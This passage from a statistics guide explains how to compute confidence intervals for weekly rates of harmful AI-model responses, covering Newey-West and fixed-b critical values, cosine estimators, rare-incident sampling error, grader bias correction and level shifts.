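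Giving coverage heavy weight seems right for incident rates, because an interval that is too narrow can lead a developer to announce a change in harmful behaviour when there was only ordinary variation. Making the interval too wide mostly delays the answer, although the delay can be serious if the harm is severe.

### Critical values for a noisy variance estimate

In the traditional theory, the series grows so much faster than S that the noise in Ω̂ disappears. The ratio of the estimation error to its standard error then follows a normal distribution, and 1.96 is the correct multiplier. With only 52 weeks of data, however, S = 10 is almost a fifth of the length of the series, and Ω̂ is far from exact.

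Kiefer and Vogelsang (2005) instead assume that S stays a fixed fraction b = S/T of the series length, however long the series gets. Ω̂ then stays noisy even in a very long series, but the distribution of Ω̂/Ω depends only on b and the weighting scheme. Dividing the estimation error by the standard error therefore cancels the unknown Ω, and the resulting ratio has a known distribution with fatter tails than the normal. The 97.5th percentile of this distribution is the fixed-b critical value for a 95% interval.

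The fixed-b distribution also accounts for the reduction in Ω̂ from estimating the mean. When S is a fraction b of the series length, subtracting the average multiplies the expected Ω̂ by about 1 − b + b²/3, or 0.73 for b = 0.3, even if the weeks are unrelated. The small-sample adjustment in many software packages is therefore unnecessary with fixed-b critical values, though it does little harm.

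The distribution isn't one of the standard ones, so spreadsheets have no function for it. Kiefer and Vogelsang fitted a cubic to simulated percentiles, and for a 95% interval with Newey-West weights it is

critical value = 1.96 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³.

A developer can check the critical value with a short simulation that generates many long series of independent normal numbers. For each series, the simulation computes the average and its Newey-West standard error with S = bT, then divides the average by the standard error. The absolute values of 95% of these ratios should lie below the critical value.

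In slides from January 2018, Lazarus and colleagues report tests of a mean on independent data, with an S that left the variance estimate with about 8 degrees of freedom. The tests rejected the true mean 11.2% of the time with the normal critical value and 4.8% of the time with the fixed-b value. S = 10 in a 52-week series leaves about the same number of degrees of freedom.

The 20-week example shows why nobody should combine the larger S with the old multiplier. The new rule gives S = 6, for which Ω̂ is 44.7 and the standard error is √(44.7/20) = 1.49. Since b = 6/20 = 0.3, the critical value is 2.87. The two methods compare as follows:

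| Method | S | Standard error | Multiplier | Half-width | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook rule | 3 | 1.54 | 1.96 | 3.0 | 47.0–53.0 |
| New rule with fixed-b value | 6 | 1.49 | 2.87 | 4.3 | 45.7–54.3 |
| New S with old multiplier | 6 | 1.49 | 1.96 | 2.9 | 47.1–52.9 |

The standard error is slightly smaller with S = 6 than with S = 3, so the interval is wider with S = 6 only because its critical value is larger. Using S = 6 with a critical value of 1.96 would make the interval narrower than the textbook one.

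Any Newey-West command can compute the standard error, as long as the user enters S in that package's convention and replaces the multiplier by hand. The user should also switch off prewhitening, because the cubic above does not apply to prewhitened estimators. Lazarus and colleagues left these estimators out of their comparison because no fixed-b distribution was available for them.

### The equal-weighted cosine estimator

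The second method that Lazarus and colleagues recommend avoids the unusual critical values. It estimates the long-run variance by measuring how strongly the series moves in a few slow waves. For wave number j, compute

Λⱼ = √(2/T) × the sum of dₜ cos(πj(t − ½)/T) over all T weeks,

where dₜ is again the deviation of week t from the average. Then average the squares of Λ₁ to Λ_ν, where ν is the number of waves, to get Ω̂. The standard error of the mean is √(Ω̂/T), as before.

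The first wave completes half a cycle over the whole sample, the second a full cycle, the third one and a half, and so on. A series with slow movements has large Λs for these waves. Each cosine adds up to zero over the sample, so subtracting the average from the series doesn't change the Λs. In a long series, each Λⱼ for a slow wave is approximately normal with variance Ω, and the Λs are nearly independent of each other. The average of ν squared Λs therefore behaves like a sample variance with ν degrees of freedom, and the correct multiplier comes from the t distribution with ν degrees of freedom.

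The recommended number of waves is

ν = 0.4T^(2/3), rounded down.

For 52 weeks, this gives 5 waves and a multiplier of 2.57. The waves have cycles of 104, 52, 35, 26 and 21 weeks. Using more waves would make the estimate less noisy, but it would also bias the estimate downward, because the added waves would have shorter cycles, which contain less of the variance of a persistent series.

The following table applies all three rules to series of different lengths. The first row is the length of the GPT-5 window in the OpenAI study:

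| Weeks | S, textbook rule | S, new rule | Fixed-b critical value | Cosine terms | t critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2 | 5 | 3.05 | 2 | 4.30 |
| 20 | 3 | 6 | 2.87 | 2 | 4.30 |
| 26 | 3 | 7 | 2.78 | 3 | 3.18 |
| 52 | 3 | 10 | 2.54 | 5 | 2.57 |
| 104 | 4 | 14 | 2.37 | 8 | 2.31 |
| 200 | 5 | 19 | 2.25 | 13 | 2.16 |

The cosine method is fragile with only two or three terms. In the 20-week example, the squares of the first three Λs are 19.8, 4.6 and 328.7, so going from two terms to three raises the standard error from 0.78 to 2.43 and the half-width from 3.4 to 7.7. The third cosine wave has a cycle of about 13 weeks, close to the roughly 12 weeks between the example's peaks.

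The number of terms depends on rounding. For 20 weeks, the rule gives 2.95, which rounds down to 2. But the constant 0.4 is itself rounded from 0.41, which would give 3.02 and therefore 3 terms. An interval that more than doubles because of rounding isn't much use, so Newey-West with a fixed-b critical value is more practical for series shorter than about six months. Its weights change gradually with S, so no single wave is added or dropped all at once.

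With a year or more of data, either Newey-West or the cosine method is reasonable. Lazarus and colleagues found the cosine method slightly better for a single coefficient and Newey-West better for testing several at once. Quadratic spectral weights have the best theoretical trade-off between excess rejection and power, but they did not meaningfully outperform the cosine method in Lazarus and colleagues' simulations, and they also need special critical values.

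### How well the rules work with 200 observations

Lazarus and colleagues tested the methods on simulated series of 200 observations. In the simplest design they regressed one series on another that had no effect on it, and counted how often a 5% test wrongly found one. The explanatory variable and the error both followed first-order autoregressions. The dependence in the table is the coefficient for their product, whose long-run variance the method has to estimate:

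| Dependence | Textbook rule with 1.96 | New rule with fixed-b values | Cosine method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 0.5 | 11.4% | 7.9% | 7.1% |
| 0.7 | 18.0% | 10.8% | 9.7% |

A perfect method would reject the true value 5% of the time in every case. The test rejects the true value exactly when the 95% interval misses it, so at a dependence of 0.7 the interval's coverage is 82% under the textbook rule and 89% under the new one. The new rule removes more than half of the excess rejections, but its intervals are still too narrow.

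The results for a plain mean are better. With a dependence of 0.7, the textbook test rejected the true mean nearly 14% of the time. In a more realistic design, the team fitted a model to 207 quarterly series on the US economy and simulated each 50,000 times with normally distributed shocks. For 95% of the series, the test of the mean rejected the true value at most 16% of the time under the textbook rule, 8% under the new rule and 6% with the cosines. The worst-case loss of power was 8 percentage points with either new method and 3 with the textbook one, but the improvement is worth that loss. The team filtered slow trends out of the economic data first, so these results don't cover series that drift.

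They also tested the other extreme, where S equals the whole length of the series. For a mean with a dependence of 0.7, this reduced power by 23 percentage points in the worst case. Very long lags are also harmful if the series contains a lasting jump in its mean.

Two hundred weeks is nearly four years, far longer than any model in the OpenAI study stayed in service. For shorter series, the approximation 0.115 × ω/S can be used to estimate the rejection rate roughly. With a dependence of 0.7, the estimate is 8.1% for 52 weeks and 10.2% for 20 weeks. These figures are probably too low, because Newey-West tests rejected more often than the approximation predicts even in the simulations with 200 observations.

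### Series with a dependence above 0.7

The new rules are meant for series no more persistent than a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.7. With a coefficient of 0.7, about half of a week's deviation from the mean remains after two weeks and 6% after eight. An incident rate that rises when a jailbreak spreads and falls back within a month is probably within this limit, but one that follows the school year may not be.

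The methods get much worse beyond the limit. In the 2018 slides, Lazarus and colleagues report tests of a mean at dependences of 0.9 and 0.95. With 8 cosine terms, the tests rejected the true mean 11.1% of the time at 0.9 and 22.9% at 0.95. With 16 terms, they rejected it 19.4% and 36.6% of the time. Newey-West with S equal to the series length and fixed-b values had the lowest rejection rates of the unprewhitened methods, 9.0% and 13.2%, but it loses much power, as described above.

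A developer who expects more persistence can use a larger constant than 1.3. The article gives 1.66 for a dependence of 0.8 and 2.42 for 0.9, which mean S = 12 and S = 18 for 52 weeks. With S = 18, the critical value is 3.02, and the Newey-West sum captures 55% of the long-run variance at a dependence of 0.9, compared with 38% for S = 10. If the developer is confident that the dependence is at most 0.5, a constant of 0.91 is enough, which means S = 7 for 52 weeks.

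The autocorrelation between adjacent weeks can understate the dependence of an incident rate, because sampling error adds only to γ₀ and so pulls the measured autocorrelation towards zero. In the earlier illustration with 27,000 graded responses a week, the actual rate had an autocorrelation of 0.6 at one week, but the measured rate has an autocorrelation of only 0.37. The slow movement remains in the measured series, and its ω is 1.62, the same as for a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.56. The coefficient of 0.56 is therefore the figure to compare with the limit of 0.7.

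Andrews' automatic method has the same problem when it fits a first-order autoregression to the measured rates. With 52 weeks of data, the estimated coefficient would be near 0.37 and the formula would give S = 3.9, whereas the correct ω gives 5.9. A fixed rule such as 1.3T^(1/2) avoids this problem because it doesn't use the measured autocorrelation.

Switching to daily rates does not solve a developer's shortage of weeks either. A year then has 364 observations instead of 52, but no more slow movements. Leaving sampling error aside, an autocorrelation of 0.7 from week to week corresponds to about 0.95 from day to day, which is well beyond the limit. The cosine rule would allow 20 terms for the 364 days, and the fastest wave would have a cycle of only 36 days, compared with 21 weeks in the weekly calculation. The daily interval would look more precise mainly because it replaced information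 about slow movements with information about faster ones.

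## Rare incidents, uneven samples and grader mistakes

The measured rate in week t is μ + uₜ + eₜ, where μ is the long-run rate, uₜ is the real movement of that week's traffic around it, and eₜ is the sampling error. Harmful responses are so rare that sampling error is often the largest source of variation in a weekly series. Newey-West still gives a usable standard error, but the sampling error makes the autocorrelation hard to see.

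### Splitting a week's variance

If the developer draws a fresh random sample each week, the real movement and the sampling error are unrelated, so their variances add up:

variance of the measured rate = variance of uₜ + μ(1 − μ)/n,

where n is the number of responses graded that week and μ is a proportion. The GPT-5 data of Williams and colleagues cover about 200,000 conversations in some 14 weeks, or about 14,600 a week. For five of their categories, this gives the following weekly figures:

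| Category | GPT-5 rate per 100,000 | Expected incidents a week | Sampling error per 100,000 (one standard deviation) | Weeks with no incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 10.1 | 22 | almost none |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 4.7 | 15 | 1% |
| Hate | 11.4 | 1.7 | 9 | 19% |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 0.8 | 6 | 44% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 0.4 | 4 | 70% |

The last column assumes that the actual rate never changes. A chart of weekly self-harm rates would therefore jump between 0, 7 and 14 per 100,000 even if the model and its users behaved identically every week.

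To estimate how much the true rate varies from week to week, a developer can subtract the average sampling variance from the variance of the weekly rates. If the sexual-content rates had a variance of 700, subtracting the sampling variance of 475 (a standard deviation of about 22) would leave 225, a standard deviation of 15. With 14 weeks of data, however, the typical error of this variance estimate is about 300, so the estimate could easily be zero or negative. After a year, the typical error would still be about 150.

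Safari, Altman and Leroux (2017), in *Parameter-driven models for time series of count data*, give the same split for counts. In a week with m expected incidents, the count has variance m + σ²m², where σ is the size of the real movement relative to the mean. The first term is the sampling error. With σ = 0.2, the two terms are equal at 25 incidents a week, and sampling error is the larger term below that.

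With larger samples, sampling error can stop being the main source of day-to-day variation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates every day what share of views goes to content that violates a policy. The paper attributes the variation in many policy areas less to sampling error than to labelling decisions and changes in the mix of topics. The system's typical configurations label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day, compared with about 2,100 responses a day in the GPT-5 sample.

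### Autocorrelation that sampling error hides

Suppose the real movement in the sexual-content rate has a standard deviation of 15 and autocorrelations of 0.7, 0.49, 0.343 and so on. Both figures are assumptions. Sampling error adds 475 to the variance and nothing to the covariances between weeks, so the autocorrelation of the measured rate at a lag of one week is only

0.7 × 225/(225 + 475) = 0.22.

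Even when weeks are unrelated, autocorrelations estimated from T weeks have a standard deviation of about 1/√T, which is 0.27 for 14 weeks and 0.14 for 52. A developer who found an autocorrelation of 0.22 would usually conclude that the weeks were independent.

Treating the weeks as independent would make the interval much too narrow. The autocorrelations are small (0.22, 0.16, 0.11 and so on), but they are all positive, so their effects add up. The long-run variance is 475 + 225 × 5.67 = 1,750, or 2.5 times the variance of a single week. Assuming independence therefore understates the standard error by a factor of √2.5, about 1.6. For a series of only 14 weeks, the exact formula gives a factor of 1.5.

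The effect depends on how common the incidents are. The next table keeps the sample at 14,600 responses a week and the real movement at 22% of the rate, with the same autocorrelations:

| Rate per 100,000 | Sampling error | Real movement | Measured autocorrelation at one week | Factor by which the independent formula understates the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.03 | 1.1 |
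| 69.4 | 22 | 15 | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| 268 | 43 | 58 | 0.45 | 2.0 |

For the rarest incidents, autocorrelation of this size hardly matters, because nearly all the variation is sampling error. In the middle row, it matters but is very hard to detect, so a developer shouldn't test for autocorrelation first and drop the correction if the test finds nothing. Newey-West doesn't require such a test. With S = 10 and a known mean, its estimate averages 81% of the true long-run variance in the middle row.

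### Weeks with unequal samples

The number of graded responses often differs from week to week. The developer can average the weekly rates with equal weights, or pool the weeks by dividing total incidents by total graded responses, which gives more weight to weeks with larger samples.

The equally weighted mean and the pooled rate can differ widely if the sample size is related to the incident rate. Suppose a developer grades 10,000 responses in each of eight ordinary weeks and finds 50 incidents per 100,000, but grades 60,000 in each of two weeks when a jailbreak is circulating and finds 120 per 100,000. The equally weighted mean is 64 per 100,000 and the pooled rate is 92. If the developer graded more responses because of the jailbreak, the pooled rate overstates how often incidents occur. If the sample grew because traffic grew sixfold, the pooled rate is the better estimate of the share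 of all responses that were incidents.

When weekly sample sizes are unrelated to the rate, the choice between pooling all responses and weighting weeks equally affects only precision. Suppose half of 14 weeks have three times as many graded responses as the other half, with the same total as before. Pooling reduces the sampling error of the average from 6.7 to 5.8 per 100,000. But it averages real changes in the rate over the equivalent of 11 equally weighted weeks instead of 14, even if the weeks are unrelated. Pooling is therefore better for rare incidents, and equal weights are better when real changes cause most of the variation.

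The standard error has to match the average, so for the pooled rate the developer replaces the deviations in the Newey-West formula with the difference between each week's incidents and the number expected at the pooled rate. Rules of thumb about an "effective number" of independent weeks are less reliable here. *Direct comparisons of European primary and secondary frequency standards via satellite techniques* (2019) derives the variance of a weighted mean of autocorrelated clock data and warns that the effective number can mislead when the weights are unequal, especially if some are close to zero.

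Samples can also be deliberately uneven within a week. Pinterest's system samples items with more views and higher risk scores more often, then weights each sampled item to correct for this. At the same labelling cost, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, multiplying the sampling weight by the risk score narrowed the interval by 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few items with huge correction weights dominated the estimate. An AI developer could use a cheap classifier's score in the same way. The binomial formula no longer applies to the resulting weekly rates, but Newey-West works on them as usual.

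### Regression on counts

Poisson regression handles unequal samples and keeps the estimated rate positive. It models the logarithm of the expected count:

log(expected incidents in week t) = log(nₜ) + β.

The term log(nₜ), called the offset, has a fixed coefficient of 1, so doubling the number of graded responses doubles the expected number of incidents. With no other variables, the estimate of eᵝ is exactly the pooled rate. The regression is useful because the developer can add terms, such as one for a new release.

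Ordinary Poisson standard errors assume that each count varies only by chance around a constant rate. A HAC standard error drops this assumption. The following 14 weeks are invented, with 140 incidents in 200,000 graded responses, or 70 per 100,000:

| Week | Responses graded | Incidents | Expected at 70 per 100,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 19 | 14 | 5 |
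| 3 | 20,000 | 13 | 14 | −1 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| 7 | 10,000 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| 9 | 20,000 | 7 | 14 | −7 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 9 | 14 | −5 |
| 11 | 10,000 | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| 12 | 10,000 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 13 | 10,000 | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| 14 | 20,000 | 17 | 14 | 3 |

The calculation is as follows:

1. The rule S = 1.3T^(1/2) gives S = 5. The autocovariances of the differences at lags 0 to 4 are 14.86, 5.07, 2.79, 2.86 and −2.43.
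2. With the declining weights, Ω̂ = 14.86 + 2 × (0.8 × 5.07 + 0.6 × 2.79 + 0.4 × 2.86 − 0.2 × 2.43) = 27.6.
3. The standard error of the average difference is √(27.6/14) = 1.40 incidents a week. Dividing by the average count of 10 gives 0.14, the standard error of β.
4. The fixed-b critical value for 14 weeks is 3.05, so the interval for β extends 0.43 to each side.
5. Since e^0.43 is about 1.54, the interval for the rate runs from 70/1.54 to 70 × 1.54, or from 46 to 107 per 100,000.

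The ordinary Poisson interval, with a standard error of 1/√140 and a multiplier of 1.96, would run from 59 to 83. The fixed-b value is only approximate here because the sample sizes vary.

Safari and colleagues tested such standard errors on simulated Poisson counts driven by a hidden autocorrelated process, in series of 100 and 1,000 observations. The Poisson regression ignores the hidden process, but its estimates were nearly unbiased. For a yes-or-no explanatory variable, the HAC-type standard error was accurate. In one design it averaged 0.026, while the actual standard deviation of the estimates was 0.025. For a trend, it averaged 0.039 when the correct figure was 0.068. It was also too small for the intercept, which is the β of an average rate. Safari and colleagues used only one lag, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

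They also analysed 168 months of US polio cases, where the autocorrelation left after fitting the regression was a modest 0.17. Their method gave the intercept a standard error of 0.112. An older method gave 0.040, or 0.205 with the added assumption that the hidden process was a first-order autoregression. These standard errors span a fivefold range even with 14 years of data, which is a good reason to be cautious about a standard error estimated from 14 weeks.

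A developer can instead model the hidden process explicitly. *Generalised Linear Models Driven by Latent Processes* (2026) extends this approach from counts to other kinds of series, with measles cases in a German state as one example. The extra assumptions would be hard to check with data from one model's short deployment.

### Intervals for very few incidents

A symmetric interval works badly for rates near zero. For one week of self-harm data at 5.6 per 100,000, it would be 5.6 plus or minus 12, which includes negative rates. To avoid this, we can compute the interval for the logarithm of the rate and convert its ends back, as the regression model in the polio and 14-week examples does. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the closely related logit transformation, log(p/(1 − p)), to improve coverage near 0 and 1, though its simulations include no rates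 below 10%.

A series with no incidents needs another method, because the logarithm of zero doesn't exist and Newey-West gives an interval of zero width when every weekly rate is zero, since nothing deviates from the mean. An exact 95% upper limit is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no incidents falls to 5%. For n independent responses, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the limit is about 3/n. Sheahan and Carroll note that a rate of about 3 per 100,000 gives a 95% chance of at least one incident in 100,000 samples. Zero incidents in a week of 14,600 responses therefore rule out only rates above about 21 per 100,000.

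Exact limits also exist for small counts above zero. For 11 incidents in 200,000 responses, the exact 95% Poisson limits are 2.7 and 9.8 per 100,000. They account only for sampling error, so they are too narrow for the long-run rate if incidents come in bursts.

A developer who wants to smooth incident rates by adding a small constant to each count should pool the weeks first. Williams and colleagues used Jeffreys smoothing, (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of incidents and N the sample size, to keep the ratios between rates finite. This is harmless for a sample of 200,000, but applying it to each week separately would add about 3.4 per 100,000 to every weekly rate and raise an average of 5.6 per 100,000 to about 9.0.

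All these limits assume that responses are independent, which fails when the same user contributes several. Suppose a week's sample contains 10 incidents. If they come from 10 users, the standard error is √10/14,600, or 22 per 100,000. If one user accounts for six of them and four other users for one each, the developer should use a clustered standard error, which adds up each user's incidents before squaring. The squares sum to 6² + 4 × 1² = 40, so the standard error is √40/14,600, or 43 per 100,000. This calculation ignores the tiny number of incidents expected from each user.

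A random sample of responses from a service with many millions of users will rarely include the same person twice. Clustering matters more for small products and for samples of whole conversations. Newey-West on weekly rates already accounts for clustering, since clustered incidents make the weekly rates vary more. But a developer who subtracts only the simple binomial variance from the variance of the weekly rates will mistake the extra variation from clustering for real changes in the incident rate.

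### Daily or weekly rates

The effective number of observations shows how little daily rates add to the information about the long-run rate. It is the variance of one observation divided by the variance of the mean. *Uncertainties in the Static Dielectric Constants computed from Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2019) gives it as

n/(1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/n)ρⱼ), with j running from 1 to n − 1,

where ρⱼ is the autocorrelation at lag j. Take real movement alone, with an autocorrelation of 0.7 from one week to the next, and treat each weekly value as a snapshot. Fourteen weekly values are then worth 3.07 independent ones. The 98 daily values over the same period have an autocorrelation of 0.95 from day to day and are worth 3.12.

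*Parametric Inference for Discretely Observed Subordinate Diffusions* (2017) reports the same effect in a simulation covering 2,000 days. Observing the process 100 times as often, for 200,000 observations in all, did little to make the estimate of the long-run mean more precise. Reducing its standard error would require observing the process over a longer period.

Autocorrelation is also harder to see in daily data. With 2,100 graded responses a day, the sampling variance of the sexual-content rate is seven times the weekly one, and the measured autocorrelation from one day to the next is only 0.06. Yet treating the days as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of 1.8 or more in a long series. Dobi and colleagues correct for autocorrelation in a seven-day average by multiplying its variance by 1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/7)ρⱼ, with j from 1 to 6. This accounts for correlation within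 the seven days, but the standard error of the long-run rate also depends on longer lags.

Weekly rates are simpler to use for the confidence interval than daily rates, and they average out differences between weekdays and weekends. Daily rates are useful for finding the day a sudden change happened.

### A constant grader bias

Every calculation so far concerns the rate at which the grader flags responses. This differs from the true rate if the grader makes mistakes. Let r be the share of true incidents that the grader flags, and f the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. Then

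measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

When incidents are this rare, f matters more than r. Suppose a grader catches 80% of incidents (r = 0.8) and wrongly flags only 20 of every 100,000 acceptable responses (f = 0.0002). A true rate of 50 per 100,000 then gives a measured rate of about 40 + 20 = 60. If the true rate halves to 25, the measured rate falls by only a third, to about 20 + 20 = 40.

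Standard errors do not reflect this bias, because it is the same every week and so cancels out of the deviations from the average. Grading more responses narrows the interval but leaves it centered on the wrong value.

The formula can be reversed to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f)/(r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders and build an interval that includes the uncertainty in r and f, which people estimate from a human-labelled set. If θ is the true rate and the set contains m₁ true incidents and m₀ acceptable responses, the variance is approximately

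[variance of the measured rate + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁]/(r − f)².

They use the binomial variance for the first term. For a long-run rate, the developer should use the Newey-West variance Ω̂/T instead.

The second term can be large relative to the incident rate when incidents are rare. With the example's grader and 1,000 acceptable responses in the human-labelled set, this term alone gives a standard error of 56 per 100,000, more than the true rate of 50. Reducing it to 5 would take about 125,000 human labels. Grading more weeks doesn't reduce it, because the same error in f affects every week. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about automated judgments in general, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections based on small human-labelled sets can be unstable.

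It takes less work to have people check the flagged responses. If they confirm 98 of the 140 incidents in the earlier example, the confirmed rate is 49 per 100,000. The true rate over those responses is higher if the grader missed any incidents. Missed incidents are harder to count. If people read 2,000 randomly chosen unflagged responses and find none, the missed rate could still be as high as 150 per 100,000. Sampling by risk score helps here too, provided the weights correct for the uneven sampling.

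The human-labelled set should resemble the traffic. Lee and colleagues show that their correction remains unbiased under some differences between the two, provided r and f are the same in both. A grader that mistakes crime fiction for help with violence will have a different f on a set without fiction. Pinterest therefore draws its validation items with the same sampling design as the main sample. It normally reports the uncorrected rate and applies the correction when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. For a measured rate of 69 per 100,000, that threshold is about 7 per 100,000.

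### When the grader changes

A new grader model or prompt changes r and f, so the level of the series shifts as if the product had changed. If another company runs the grader model, it may change the model without notice.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes by having the current grader repeatedly re-score a fixed set of human-labelled responses, called anchors. Changes in the product or its users can't affect the anchors, so any lasting change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels must come from the grader. The method attributes the change to the grader if an alarm on the anchors comes before an alarm on the main series, or soon enough after it.

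Li tested this on two real grader changes. The method detected the grader's switch to a different model version in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A stricter grading prompt also set off the alarm on the main series, and the method correctly attributed the alarm to the grader in 110 of 120 such runs. These experiments tracked average quality scores. For incident rates, the anchors would need to include many true incidents and near misses, because a random set of a few hundred responses would contain almost none.

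*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a similar routine in production, with fresh labels instead of fixed anchors. People label about 300 explanations a week, sampled from each of the grader's possible decisions and favoring newer items. The team adjusts the grader when agreement falls too far. This kind of selection is necessary because, at a rate of 69 incidents per 100,000 responses, a uniform weekly sample of 300 would contain an incident only about once in five weeks.

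Each adjustment to the grader can make incident rates from before and after it hard to compare. A developer who deliberately changes the grader should therefore re-grade the stored samples from earlier weeks with the new version.

### Prediction-powered inference with Newey-West

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine predictions with a few true labels. It averages the predictions, then subtracts their average error, which it estimates from the labelled cases. The standard version assumes independent observations. In October 2026, Rizvi and colleagues proposed a version for time series, in which the estimate is

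θ̂ = (average prediction over the unlabelled times) − (average of prediction minus truth over the labelled times),

and the 95% interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(Ω̂₁/T₁ + Ω̂₂/T₂).

Here Ω̂₁ is the Newey-West long-run variance of the predictions over the T₁ unlabelled times, and Ω̂₂ is the Newey-West long-run variance of the prediction errors over the T₂ labelled times. For incident rates, the grader's weekly rate would be the prediction and a rate based on human labels would be the truth.

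They tested the method in the insurance simulation described earlier, with 121 locations and 100 data sets for each weather scenario. Each data set had 4,000 labelled days, preceded by 16,000 days with weather data only. They used 50 of the labelled days to fit the predictor and the other 3,950 to estimate its error. The predictor was deliberately wrong: it was linear, while payouts depended on the square of the weather variable. The results were as follows:

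| Method | Coverage, milder weather | Coverage, more extreme weather |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered, ignoring time dependence | 31% | 33% |
| Newey-West on the labelled days only | 92% | 88% |
| Prediction-powered with Newey-West | 93% | 93% |

The new intervals were also about 40% narrower than Newey-West intervals computed from the labelled days alone, because the predictions added information from the 16,000 earlier days.

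Rizvi and colleagues conjecture that the interval is valid in long series, but have only sketched a proof. The hardest step is showing that they can treat a predictor fitted on part of the series as fixed in the rest of the calculation. A grader that the developer built on other data would largely avoid this problem. The method also needs the prediction errors to be stationary, so an unnoticed grader update would invalidate it. For a series as short as GPT-5's 14 weeks, the multiplier of 1.96 would also be too small.

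Developers would usually have people label some responses from the same weeks that the grader covers. This makes the two averages correlated, so adding their variances can give a confidence interval of the wrong width. A simpler approach is to compute a corrected rate for each week and apply Newey-West, with its fixed-b critical value, to the corrected series.

The corrected series will be noisy unless people focus their labeling on responses the grader is likely to get wrong. If the grader is wrong on 30 of every 100,000 responses and people label 300 at random each week, the correction alone has a standard deviation of 100 per 100,000, compared with 22 for the sampling error in the sexual-content rate.

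## Checking for drift, cycles and level shifts

A Newey-West interval for the long-run rate makes sense only if the series has a long-run rate. If the mean jumps or drifts, software still returns an interval without any warning. A jump usually inflates the standard error, while slow drift leaves it much too small.

### How much rates move within one deployment

Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates varied within a deployment with how much they changed from one deployment to the next. They divided the larger rate by the smaller, so a rise from 20 to 40 and a fall from 40 to 20 both count as a factor of two. At the median across categories, rates varied more within a deployment than between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile the opposite was true, so the largest changes came with new models. The rate of hateful content, for example, rose from 11.4 per 100,000 under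 GPT-5 to 38.0 under GPT-5.1.

Some of the variation in weekly rates within deployments must be sampling error. At GPT-5's harassment rate, an average week's sample contains about 4.7 incidents. Even if the actual rate never changed, the measured rates in half of all pairs of weeks would differ by a factor of about 1.5 or more. Two whole deployments with the same actual rate and 200,000 responses each would typically differ by a factor of only 1.1. The team dropped the weeks with small samples, which removes the noisiest weeks, but the remaining weekly rates are still noisier than the rates for whole deployments.

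Because system prompts and other settings also changed during deployments, the comparison can't show how much the rates would move if the model, prompt and safeguards all stayed fixed. Taking the result at face value, the team suggested that the most recent traffic may give better forecasts than a long window, although a long window protects better against seasonal effects. A developer computing a confidence interval has the same choice, because including older weeks adds data that may come from a different system.

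None of the published series is long enough to reveal a yearly cycle. The longest, GPT-5's, covers 14 weeks.

### A level shift in the middle of a year

Suppose the actual rate is 35 per 100,000 for 26 weeks and 65 for the next 26, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. The average over the 52 weeks is about 50. Ignoring the noise, each week is 15 below the average before the jump and 15 above it afterwards.

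The product of two weeks' deviations is 225 if both weeks are on the same side of the jump and −225 if they are on opposite sides. At lag j there are T − j pairs of weeks, and for lags up to 26 exactly j of them straddle the jump. The other T − 2j pairs do not. The jump therefore adds

225 × [(T − 2j) − j]/T = 225 × (1 − 3j/T)

to the estimated autocovariance at lag j. At lag 0 it adds 225 to a noise variance of 100, and at lag 1 it adds 212 to nothing. The estimated autocorrelation at one week is about 0.65, although the noise is independent.

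Casini, Deng and Perron (2021), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, prove a general version of this for long series. If a share r of the series has mean μ₁ and the rest has mean μ₂, the jump adds

r(1 − r)(μ₂ − μ₁)²

to the estimated autocovariance at every fixed lag. This is 0.5 × 0.5 × 30² = 225 in the example. In a 52-week series the addition shrinks as the lag grows and turns negative after about 17 weeks, because the estimated autocovariances have to sum to zero.

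The rule S = 1.3T^(1/2) gives S = 10 for 52 weeks. The contribution of the jump to Ω̂ is then

225 × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/10)(1 − 3j/52)] = 1,822, with j running from 1 to 9.

Adding the noise variance of 100 gives 1,922, and the standard error is √(1,922/52) = 6.1. Without the jump it would be √(100/52) = 1.4. The damage grows with the number of lags:

| S | Standard error without the jump | Standard error with the jump | Fixed-b critical value | Half-width with the jump |
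|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 2.13 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 2.54 | 15.5 |
| 26 | 1.4 | 7.6 | 3.48 | 27 |

(These figures ignore the small reduction in the noise part of Ω̂ from subtracting the average.)

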